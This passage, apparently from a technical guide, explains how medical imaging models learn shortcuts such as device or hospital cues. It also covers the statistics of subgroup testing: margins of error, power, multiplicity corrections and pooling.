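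Even two machines of the same model can differ enough to provide a cue. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic calf scans of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. In photoacoustic imaging, a device sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound produced when the tissue absorbs the light. The scans came from two devices of the same model. One had several broken sensors and a ring-shaped noise pattern, and some of the other's sensors responded slightly too early.

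The researchers corrected for the broken sensors, the noise pattern and the early responses, but not for some other differences they knew about, such as those between the membranes of the devices' probes. After these corrections, a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, recorded at several wavelengths, it scored 0.98.

They then tested whether a network trained to detect the disease would use this information. They measured the association between device and disease with the phi coefficient,

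φ = (N₁,diseased × N₂,healthy − N₂,diseased × N₁,healthy) / √(N₁ × N₂ × N_diseased × N_healthy),

where N₁,diseased is the number of people with the disease scanned on device 1, N₁ is everyone scanned on device 1, and so on. At φ = 0 the device carries no information about the disease. At φ = −1 every patient with the disease was on device 2 and every healthy person was on device 1. Each training set had 96 people, half with the disease and half on each device, so only the pairing of device and disease varied. At φ = −0.5, for example, 36 of the 48 people with the disease were on device 2.

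The test set had 64 people, with 16 in each of the four combinations of device and disease. By changing the weight of each combination, the researchers could calculate how a network would score on a test set with any φ. In the paper's supplement, Bender and colleagues give the AUROC for each pairing of training set and test set, including these:

| φ in training | AUROC with the same φ in the test set | With φ = 0 in the test set | With the opposite φ in the test set |
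|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| −0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| −0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A developer who tested on a random held-out part of the data would see scores like those in the first column, where the networks that relied most on the device score highest. The network in the last row had learned only the device. It scored perfectly on the matching test set but ranked every pair wrongly when the association was reversed.

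Splitting the test set by device and disease showed the pattern a shortcut would produce. For the network trained at φ = −0.5, Bender and colleagues found that specificity was 50 percentage points higher on the device that had supplied most of the healthy people in training, and sensitivity was 31 points higher on the device that had supplied most of the patients. With 16 people in each combination of device and disease, these gaps amount to eight and five people, and the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity gap reaches zero. The network trained at φ = 0 had no significant gap in either measure.

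Because the researchers set φ themselves, we can be fairly sure that the association caused the reliance on the device. But they had to create that association, since I estimate from the numbers of people scanned that φ in the full collection was only about 0.05. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if, say, a clinic scanned its patients on one device and healthy volunteers on another, but not that a diagnostic tool in use has this fault. The two devices were also different versions of the same device model, which may explain some of the differences between them.

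In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, the same group (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that networks could use the patient's sex as a shortcut in this type of imaging. In the later data, the images depended much more strongly on the device than on sex.

### Matching patients on everything except the disease

A tester who suspects a single cue, such as the hospital or device, can split the test set by it, but a model may use many cues together. Splitting by 19 yes-or-no variables at once would produce more than half a million subgroups, nearly all of them empty. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by matching patients.

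Researchers collected 23,602 hip x-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A model trained on 17,587 of these images detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78 on the test set. The researchers also had records of five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen) and 14 hospital-process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

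There were good reasons to suspect these variables. The researchers trained models to predict each of them from the x-ray, and all did better than chance, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for priority. Predicting fractures from hospital-process variables alone gave an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image to those variables did not improve the result.

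To find out how much the image model depended on them, the researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and changed the images they compared them with:

1. They first chose about one image without a fracture, called a control, for each fracture, at random. The AUROC was 0.77, practically the same as before, although fractures now made up half the sample instead of 3%.
2. They then chose controls of similar age and the same sex where possible. The average age in the sample rose from 67 to 75, because people with hip fractures tend to be older. The AUROC was 0.76, so age and sex made little difference.
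3. Next they matched on all five patient variables. For each fracture, they calculated how much every possible control differed from it on these variables and took the closest one still available. The AUROC fell to 0.67.
4. Finally, they added the hospital-process variables to the matching. The AUROC fell to 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which is no better than guessing.

The score changes because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with a fracture above one without. With random controls, a typical pair might be an 80-year-old who fell and had an urgent scan in the emergency department, and a 50-year-old with long-standing pain who had a routine scan on another machine. A model can rank this pair correctly by recognising the scanner. After full matching, both patients are old, both fell, and both had an urgent scan on the same machine. Only the fracture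 distinguishes them, and this model could not detect it.

The individual steps are harder to interpret than the final result. Matching on symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners, so some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may reflect the scanner rather than pain or falls.

Matching can also remove real signal. Suppose a model scores images only by whether they show swelling around the hip, a real sign of injury. Suppose also that swelling is visible in 80% of fracture images and 10% of random controls. The model's AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.1)/2, or 0.85. Controls matched on recent falls would be bruised more often, so perhaps 40% of them would show swelling. The AUROC would then drop to 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4)/2, or 0.70, even though the model never used a hospital cue.

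Hospital-process variables raise the same difficulty. A doctor who strongly suspects a fracture may order an urgent scan, so scan priority is partly a consequence of the injury. Matching on priority selects controls whose injuries looked serious enough to be fractures, and these are harder for both models and radiologists to classify. At least when matching makes the remaining cases harder, the fall in AUROC is an upper estimate of how much of the model's performance came from shortcuts.

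But a model that detects the fracture itself should still do better than chance on matched patients. The researchers checked this with a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. That data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but the result shows that matching does not necessarily lower a good model's score.

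The Adelaide model had about twice as many training images as the New York model, and fractures were four times as common in its data. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. The New York researchers shrank the whole x-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, eight of which were more strongly associated with the scanner than with any other variable they tested. A thin fracture line would very likely have been lost in this process. The researchers chose a simple method because they needed to train many models for comparison, so their result is weak evidence of how often better-built models rely on hospital variables.

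If an image model uses the patient's details, a doctor who already knows that the patient is 80 and has fallen could count those facts twice, once directly and once through the model's score. This isn't a concern for a model that works alone, which might as well use everything that helps. Badgeley and colleagues simulated the double counting by combining the image model's output with the patient variables as if they were independent evidence. This combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used the image and the patient variables together.

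### How the testers knew where to look

In nearly all of these cases, someone suspected the proxy before splitting the data. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a pneumothorax model might learn to detect chest tubes, citing an earlier observation that such tubes were common in the NIH images. The later drain studies started from a result published by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Badgeley and colleagues chose variables that earlier research had linked to fractures or to what networks can recognise in an image. They added hospital variables after reading a study in which when a doctor ordered a laboratory test often predicted a patient's death better than the test's result did. Bender and colleagues knew that scanners had acted as shortcuts in other kinds of imaging.

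The radiologist who reviewed the pneumothorax model's errors came closest to discovering a proxy without looking for one. Even then, seeing what the missed cases had in common required someone who could recognise a chest drain and knew that it was a treatment.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable x-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a pneumonia model could have used the same information. The researchers learned only after looking at the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's x-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

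## How many cases and comparisons a subgroup test can bear

In the photoacoustic study by Bender and colleagues, a 31-point gap in sensitivity between two devices depended on five people. With numbers that small, chance can produce a gap in a model that uses no proxy, or hide one in a model that does. A tester can calculate both risks before collecting data.

### The margin of error in one subgroup

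A test can measure a model's sensitivity only on the positives. If the model catches a share p of n positives, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A sensitivity of 90% measured on 30 positive cases has a 95% confidence interval of 10.7 points either way, whether the subgroup has 100 scans or 10,000. If a tester repeated the test many times on new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Halving the margin takes four times as many positive cases.

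Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a network that detects enlarged hearts on chest x-rays. Its sensitivity was 44% ± 11 points on 908 images that also showed a lung lesion, and 47% ± 8 points on 711 images of morbidly obese patients. The figure for the obese patients was more precise, despite the smaller number of images, because more of these patients had an enlarged heart. The margins imply about 150 such cases, compared with about 80 among the patients with lung lesions.

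The simple formula fails when a model makes no mistakes. If it catches all 30 positives, the formula gives a margin of zero, although 30 patients are too few to show that the model never misses a case. A better bound is the highest miss rate that could plausibly produce this result. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in 30 positives is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 9.5%. As a rule of thumb, zero misses in n positives is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 positives.

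The Wilson interval avoids the problem by adjusting the formula for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval for sensitivity runs from 74% to 97% for a model that catches 27 of 30 positives, and from 89% to 100% for one that catches all 30. *meval*, a statistical toolbox for subgroup comparisons (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), uses this interval for sensitivity and other simple proportions.

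These bounds matter most for conflicting cases, which are usually rare. For example, a held-out fifth of the Waterbirds training images contains about 11 waterbirds on land. A network that classified all of them correctly could still misclassify 24% of such images.

### How many cases it takes to detect a gap

To compare two subgroups, a tester usually calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model really performed equally well in both. If the p-value is below a chosen significance level, normally 5%, the tester counts the gap as real. At that level, the test gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where there is no real gap. The test can also miss a real gap, and its *power* is the probability that it detects one of a stated size. Testers commonly aim for 80% power.

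For true sensitivities p₁ and p₂, the number of positives needed in each subgroup is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a difference between 80% and 90%, the tester needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 196 positives in each subgroup. If 5% of scans are positive, each subgroup needs about 3,900 scans.

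| Sensitivities in the two subgroups | Positives needed in each | Scans in each at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 1,200 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 3,900 |
| 85% and 90% | 683 | 13,700 |
| 88% and 90% | 3,838 | 76,800 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, splitting by a variable only loosely related to the proxy requires many more cases. The partial drain detector described earlier catches 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 65% of those without. Splitting by the drain itself requires about 24 collapsed lungs in each group to detect this 30-point gap. Splitting by ward and emergency department shrinks the gap to 11.3 points and raises the requirement to about 128. Splitting at age 65 shrinks it to 1.2 points and raises the requirement to about 10,700. Labelling a few dozen drains by hand is far less work than collecting that many cases.

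A large comparison group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited positives in the better-served subgroup, the tester would need about 126 in the other to tell 80% from 90%. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) therefore treat the number of positives in the smaller group as the effective sample size. They simulated 16 diseases and 15 patient attributes with known disparities, and counted how often each attribute's gap reached significance. The count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, which rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect. Whether a gap reaches significance therefore depends partly on how many cases the subgroups have.

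Many real data sets have too few cases for subgroup tests. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) compared heart ultrasound models across racial groups and found that the non-white groups were too small to give significant results, even before correcting for multiple testing.

When a hospital archive already records diagnoses, a tester can select positive cases directly instead of collecting thousands of consecutive scans. Sutariya and Petersen did this for a chest x-ray model. They sampled 35 positives, where available, for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, which gave a test set of 1,757 scans. This gives each group equal weight, but a comparison of two groups with 35 positives each would detect a difference between 80% and 90% sensitivity only about 22% of the time.

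### What many comparisons do to the false alarms

A tester usually has more than one suspicion to check, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. This problem is called *multiplicity*. With 40 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. It is usually lower if the subgroups overlap, because the same unlucky cases affect several comparisons at once.

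The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Each of the 40 tests then has to reach 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests overlap. The stricter threshold reduces power. Because z_α rises from 1.96 to 3.23, detecting 80% against 90% requires about 414 positives per subgroup instead of 196. With only 196, a tester would detect the gap about a third of the time.

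*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and always finds at least as many gaps. With m comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

*False-discovery-rate control* limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that a tester flags. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester finds the largest rank k at which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then flags that gap and all those with smaller p-values. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented test with ten comparisons, in which the other five were all above 0.2:

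| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |

Without a correction, the tester would flag five gaps. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related. A stricter variant, Benjamini–Yekutieli, works under any dependence but divides the cut-offs by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, this divisor is about 4.3.

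Whether and how to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 4 of 40 subgroups have a real gap (80% versus 90%), and each comparison has 196 positives per side. With no correction, a tester can expect to find 3.2 of the real gaps and raise 1.8 false alarms. With Bonferroni, the expected numbers are 1.3 and 0.05. If a false alarm takes a radiologist a day of looking at images, and a missed gap means a hospital uses a model that overlooks untreated patients, the uncorrected list is clearly the better guide to what to examine next. It would be a poor basis for publishing a claim or withdrawing a product, and Holm's method is more suitable for those decisions.

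False-discovery-rate control is a reasonable compromise when testing many subgroups, especially with a tolerance of 10% or 20%. It has little advantage over Bonferroni when only one or two subgroups have real gaps, because its cut-offs loosen only as the number of small p-values grows.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It controls the false discovery rate when flagging subgroups where a model does badly, but controls the probability of even one mistake when certifying that a model does well enough. To certify a subgroup, the tester assumes the model is inadequate there and needs evidence against that assumption, much as in the non-inferiority test that Seah and colleagues used. Finding no significant gap does not certify that the model is adequate, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons makes that result more likely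 even for a bad model.

### Lessons from clinical trials

Medical researchers have long argued about subgroups, because a drug that fails overall often seems to work in some group of patients. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the widely used CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised trials. They warn against the common error of testing each subgroup separately and inferring that the subgroups differ because one result is significant and the other is not. Researchers should instead test directly whether the effect differs between the subgroups.

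The same error is easy to make with a model. Suppose a developer requires a sensitivity above 80%, and the model catches 180 of 200 positives among patients on wards (90%) and 35 of 40 in the emergency department (87.5%). The ward result is significantly above 80% (p < 0.001) and the emergency result is not (p = 0.24), but this doesn't show that the model works only on the wards. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about −9 to +14 percentage points, and the emergency result isn't significant because that department had fewer positives. Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. If the model catches 108 of 120 positives in one group and 96 of 120 in another, the intervals overlap, yet the difference is significant (p = 0.03).

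Hopewell and colleagues also ask researchers to say which subgroups they specified in advance and which they chose after seeing the data, because later studies seldom confirm findings from subgroups chosen afterward. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that showed no overall benefit but seemed to help one kind of patient. Researchers then tested each treatment in a second trial on that kind of patient, and none of these trials succeeded.

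One of the treatments was glyceryl trinitrate, which lowers blood pressure. A trial of 4,011 patients found no overall effect, but among the 271 patients treated within six hours, the odds of a poor outcome were about half as high with the drug. The result looked plausible, since animal studies and a small pilot trial also favoured early treatment. But the researchers had tested 15 subgroups, which gives a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The p-value for the difference between early and late treatment was 0.031, well above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033. In the second trial, of 1,149 patients, outcomes were if anything slightly worse with the drug.

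Researchers testing another treatment, piracetam, had planned to compare patients treated before and after six hours, and found no benefit in the early group. They then moved the boundary to seven hours and reported a benefit in patients treated before then, but it was not statistically significant. A second trial stopped early because it had little chance of success, and its results remain unpublished.

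Bath and colleagues chose these examples, so five failures out of five doesn't show how often such findings are wrong. They don't recommend giving up on subgroup analysis. They note a trend towards testing differences at the 10% level, on the grounds that missing a real difference may be worse than a false alarm.

Subgroup testing is easier in some ways for models than for clinical trials. A trial's subgroup analysis compares treatment effects, each of which is a difference between treated and untreated patients. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a trial takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A subgroup test of a model compares two error rates directly, and the tester can often rerun it on more archived scans.

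A suspected proxy also gives the tester a more specific prediction than most trials have. Bath and colleagues point out that researchers could have explained a benefit of artery surgery in either sex, so researchers should state the expected direction beforehand. If a model relies on drains, its sensitivity should be higher and its specificity lower on scans with a drain. Two predictions written down in advance are much less likely to come true by chance than a significant gap is to turn up somewhere.

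Confirming a gap usually takes more data than finding it. If a result only just reaches the 5% level and the estimated gap is exactly right, a repeat test with the same number of cases has a 50% chance of reaching that level again. The true gap is often smaller than the estimate, because testers tend to follow up gaps that chance has exaggerated.

### Combinations of attributes

A model may fail only on a combination of attributes, such as collapsed lungs without a drain on portable x-rays from one scanner. Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups, three scanners and three departments make 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 360 groups. If the tester also includes broader groups that leave some attributes open, such as all women over 80, there are 3 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 1,439, not counting the whole test set. The invented test set with 1,000 collapsed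 lungs would average fewer than three in each of the 360 narrowest groups.

Statistical power can fall quickly as subgroups get narrower. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared the AUROCs of two models for predicting death in intensive care, within 158 subgroups drawn from 50,650 admissions. Power was adequate for 75% of the subgroups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. The subgroup with the highest estimated vulnerability, heart patients aged 80 or over, had 581 patients and still had too little power.

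Small subgroups can also produce too many false positives, because the usual formulas assume large samples. In simulations with 25 patients per subgroup and no real difference between the models, Adu Bonsu's procedure detected a difference 60.6% of the time. The false positive rate was much lower with about 200.

Comparing every group with every other requires many more tests, since 360 groups form 64,620 pairs. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with a *complement*, which requires only one test per group. In meval, the complement contains only the cases that differ from the group on every attribute that defines it. For women under 25, it is men aged 25 or over, which leaves out younger men and older women. This sharpens the contrast, but a gap does not show that the combination of sex and age matters, because a model that was worse for women of all ages would also produce one.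 The toolbox also lets the tester set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes, and it applies Holm's correction.

meval uses permutation tests. The tester shuffles the group labels among the cases many times and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. This works for any performance measure, including AUROC. However, plain shuffling can give the wrong rate of false alarms when two groups have the same AUROC but different sizes and spreads of scores. Sutariya and Petersen therefore divide each gap by an estimate of its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled ones, which corrects this in large samples. The main drawback is computing time, because a Bonferroni cut-off for 1,439 groups is about 0.000035, and a p-value that small requires nearly 30,000 shuffles.

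Age and other continuous variables raise a similar difficulty, because every possible cut-off creates another pair of groups. Hopewell and colleagues advise against choosing a cut-off because it gives a significant result. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, avoids the choice with a *fluctuation test*, adapted from a method that econometricians use to check whether a model's parameters are stable. The tester sorts the n cases by age and calculates a running sum of the errors:

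W(i) = (1/(σ√n)) × Σ (R_j − R̄), summed over the i youngest cases,

where R_j is the prediction minus the true value for case j, R̄ is the average of these errors, and σ is their standard deviation. If the errors do not depend on age, the sum wanders near zero. If the model overestimates for the young and underestimates for the old, the sum climbs and then falls back. A peak more than 1.358 from zero is significant at the 5% level, and its position suggests where to split. FairTree repeats the procedure within each part, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of variables.

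In simulations with 500 cases and five yes-or-no variables, one of which shifted the errors by 0.2, the fluctuation test detected a problem 93.5% of the time and a permutation test 9.0%. Both had false-alarm rates below 5%. The comparison favors the fluctuation test because that test used signed errors, while the permutation test used squared errors. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, so a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29. Measures that keep the direction of the errors, such as sensitivity and specificity, are therefore a better choice for testers than accuracy, which discards it.

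The fluctuation test still had less power when the affected group was small. With a shift of 0.25, its power was 91% when the group had 100 of the 500 cases, and 32% when it had 50. Debelak also simulated essay scoring in which the model penalised one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test always flagged something, but it identified the topic alone as the cause only 66% of the time.

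### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Corrections such as Bonferroni treat 1,439 overlapping groups as if they were 1,439 separate risks. Cherian and Candès take the overlap into account with the bootstrap, which imitates repeated testing by drawing new samples from the test set. Apart from some adjustments for very small groups, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of the same size as the test set, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all.
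2. For every group, calculate how far its gap in this sample is from its gap in the real test set, and multiply the result by √w, where w is the group's share of the cases.
3. Keep the largest of these numbers.
4. Repeat this many times, and let t be the value that 95% of the largest numbers do not exceed.
5. Subtract t/√w from each group's measured gap to get a lower bound.

In large samples, all the bounds are correct at once with 95% probability. The tester can therefore pick out the worst group after seeing the results, without further correction. The guarantee also covers some infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range.

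In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 test cases to check a model whose prediction intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. They bounded the actual rate for 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input that ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% in every range of width 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of width 2.

The bounds are loose for small groups, and the guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In another simulation, the bounds were supposed to all hold at once 90% of the time, but they did so 84% of the time with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. With 100 cases, the method could certify 15% of the ranges that truly met the required standard, compared with 74% with 1,600.

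To flag groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They tried this on COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, looking for groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which locates the problem more precisely than the well-known comparison between black and white defendants.

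### Searching in one part of the data and confirming in another

All these corrections require the tester to know how many groups they considered. A person browsing a model's errors cannot count those groups. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains could have noticed pacemakers, rotated patients or many other things. Repeating the test on CheXpert images gave better evidence than any corrected p-value from the original set would have.

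*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for subgroups automatically and tests them on separate data. It divides a data set into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for subgroups, testing their significance and evaluating the results. The search covers combinations of up to four conditions. To test a subgroup, it draws 1,000 random sets of the same size and share of positives from the testing part, and checks how often the model does at least as badly on them as on the subgroup. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for multiple comparisons.

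A basic search looked for the group with the lowest AUROC among groups of at least 20 cases. The full version also favoured groups that were large, had a balanced mix of positives and negatives, and were clearly worse than the broader groups containing them.

| Data set | Cases | Basic search: average size of the top five groups | Basic search: confirmed | Full search: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
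| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 of 5 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0 of 5 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0 of 5 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 41 |

Only one of the 25 worst-looking groups from the basic search survived testing. Most were probably due to chance, since a search through thousands of tiny groups is bound to find some with terrible scores. But a test on only 20 to 30 cases has so little power that it would also reject many real failures. Favoring large groups fixes this but risks missing small ones. In one trial, though, the full search found a group of 54 cases whose scores Siegl and colleagues had deliberately reversed.

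Setting data aside for confirmation increases the total amount needed. If the search proposes five candidates and the tester applies a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons, telling 80% from 90% takes about 292 positives per subgroup in the confirmation data. If the search used an equally large part, the total is 584. Testing all 1,439 groups on the full data with a Bonferroni correction would take about 620, so splitting the data saves little when the tester can list the groups in advance. The main advantage of splitting is that the confirmation remains valid however freely the tester searched.

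### Pooling information across small groups

A hospital with 20 scans of collapsed lungs without a drain can't learn much from them, but ten such hospitals together have 200. If they all use the same model, each can calculate the gap in the model's performance between patients with and without drains, and an analyst can average the gaps, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Averaging the gaps within hospitals, rather than pooling all the scans, keeps differences between hospitals out of the result.

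Song and Bachmann (2016), in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, studied this approach for drug trials. In their simulations, one trial with 800 patients had about a 10% chance of detecting a modest subgroup difference, while 18 such trials together had an 80% chance. They also re-examined ten trials of beta blockers for heart failure. A 2014 pooled analysis had shown that the drugs reduced deaths in patients with a normal heart rhythm but not in those with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Song and Bachmann found that the pooled difference was already significant in 1999, after five trials.

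That date is somewhat optimistic, because Song and Bachmann found it by checking the result after every trial, and stopping at the first significant result produces false positives more than 5% of the time. They still recommend adding every later trial. They also argue more broadly that researchers should report subgroup results even when they are not significant, since otherwise nobody can pool them. This conflicts with the common advice to test only a few subgroups, but reporting many results is harmless if the report lists all of them and does not single out the striking ones.

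Another approach, *shrinkage*, moves the estimate for each small group towards the average of similar groups. In a simple version,

adjusted estimate = B × group's own rate + (1 − B) × average rate, where B = τ²/(τ² + v).

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and v is the variance due to chance in the group's own rate. Suppose sensitivity averages 90% across subgroups, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model catches 14 of 20 positives in one subgroup. Then v, calculated at the average rate, is 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045, so B is 0.36 and the estimate moves from 70% to about 83%. If the model had caught 140 of 200, B would be 0.85 and the estimate about 73%.

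Shrinkage reduces the average error of the group estimates and stops very small groups from dominating a ranking of the worst. Adu Bonsu uses it as a secondary analysis for that reason. But shrinkage assumes there is no prior reason to expect a particular group to differ, and a suspected proxy is such a reason. Pulling the estimate for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain towards an average made up mostly of patients with drains would hide the failure the tester is looking for. It makes more sense to pool patients without drains across hospitals.

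## What a gap between subgroups does and does not show

Suppose a model catches 90% of the collapsed lungs in one group of patients and 70% in another, with enough cases to rule out chance. The model may be relying on a proxy that is more common in the first group, but the gap can also have other causes, or several at once.

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A learned proxy | The model looks for drains | Add or remove the drain in the image, or retrain on data where drains and disease are unrelated |
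| Different prevalence | Emergency patients have the disease more often | Compare sensitivity and specificity instead of accuracy and precision |
| Harder cases | Untreated collapses are smaller | Compare collapses of the same size |
| Worse images | Portable scanners give blurrier scans | Compare patients from the same scanner, or blur the sharper scans |
| Wrong labels | The labelling software misses more cases in one group | Ask radiologists to relabel a sample from each group |
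| One threshold | Scores run higher in one group | Compare the groups at every threshold |

### Prevalence and the choice of measure

Some measures differ between groups even when a model treats both alike. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, and in both groups the model correctly identifies 90% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones.

| | Group A (500 sick) | Group B (50 sick) |
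|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80.5% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 450 of 550, or 81.8% | 45 of 235, or 19.1% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 400 of 450, or 88.9% | 760 of 765, or 99.3% |

Group B looks much worse served by precision and better served by the last measure. Even the direction of the accuracy gap is an accident, because

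accuracy = specificity + prevalence × (sensitivity − specificity).

If the model caught 80% of the sick and cleared 90% of the healthy, accuracy would be higher in group B.

Sutariya and Petersen ran into this problem with a network that recognises malignant skin lesions. Its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but the differences mainly matched how common malignant lesions were in each. None of the differences in AUROC was significant.

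### One threshold for two sets of scores

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, though not directly on prevalence. Suppose a model's scores for healthy and sick patients follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group B, every score is half a point higher. The AUROC is 0.92 in both groups, but with an alarm threshold of 1, sensitivity is 84% in group A and 93% in group B, while specificity is 84% in group A and 69% in group B.

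Sutariya and Petersen found a similar pattern in their chest x-ray model. One of its outputs is "no finding", meaning the scan shows no disease, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model reports as healthy. Specificity for this output differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. The curves of sensitivity against false-positive rate were similar for black and white patients, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them. With only 1,757 scans, the test could have missed a modest difference in AUROC.

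Equal AUROCs do not rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut can shift scores in this way. Suppose a model adds half a point to the score of every patient with a drain. The ranking among those patients stays the same, so the AUROC within that group does not change. At a fixed threshold, though, sensitivity rises and specificity falls for that group. A tester looking for a shortcut should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity, or compare each group's sick patients with the same pool of healthy ones. In the bell-curve example, using group A's healthy patients for both comparisons gives AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96.

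### A dispute over missed illness

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first reported the racial gap in "no finding" in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on three public chest x-ray collections and on a combined set of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and used one threshold for all patients.

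In the MIMIC-CXR collection, which comes from a hospital in Boston, the networks more often classified sick patients as healthy if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic, or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. This error was most common in some combinations of these groups, such as Black patients under 20. In the NIH collection, by contrast, it was most common in men and patients over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s is based on very few scans.

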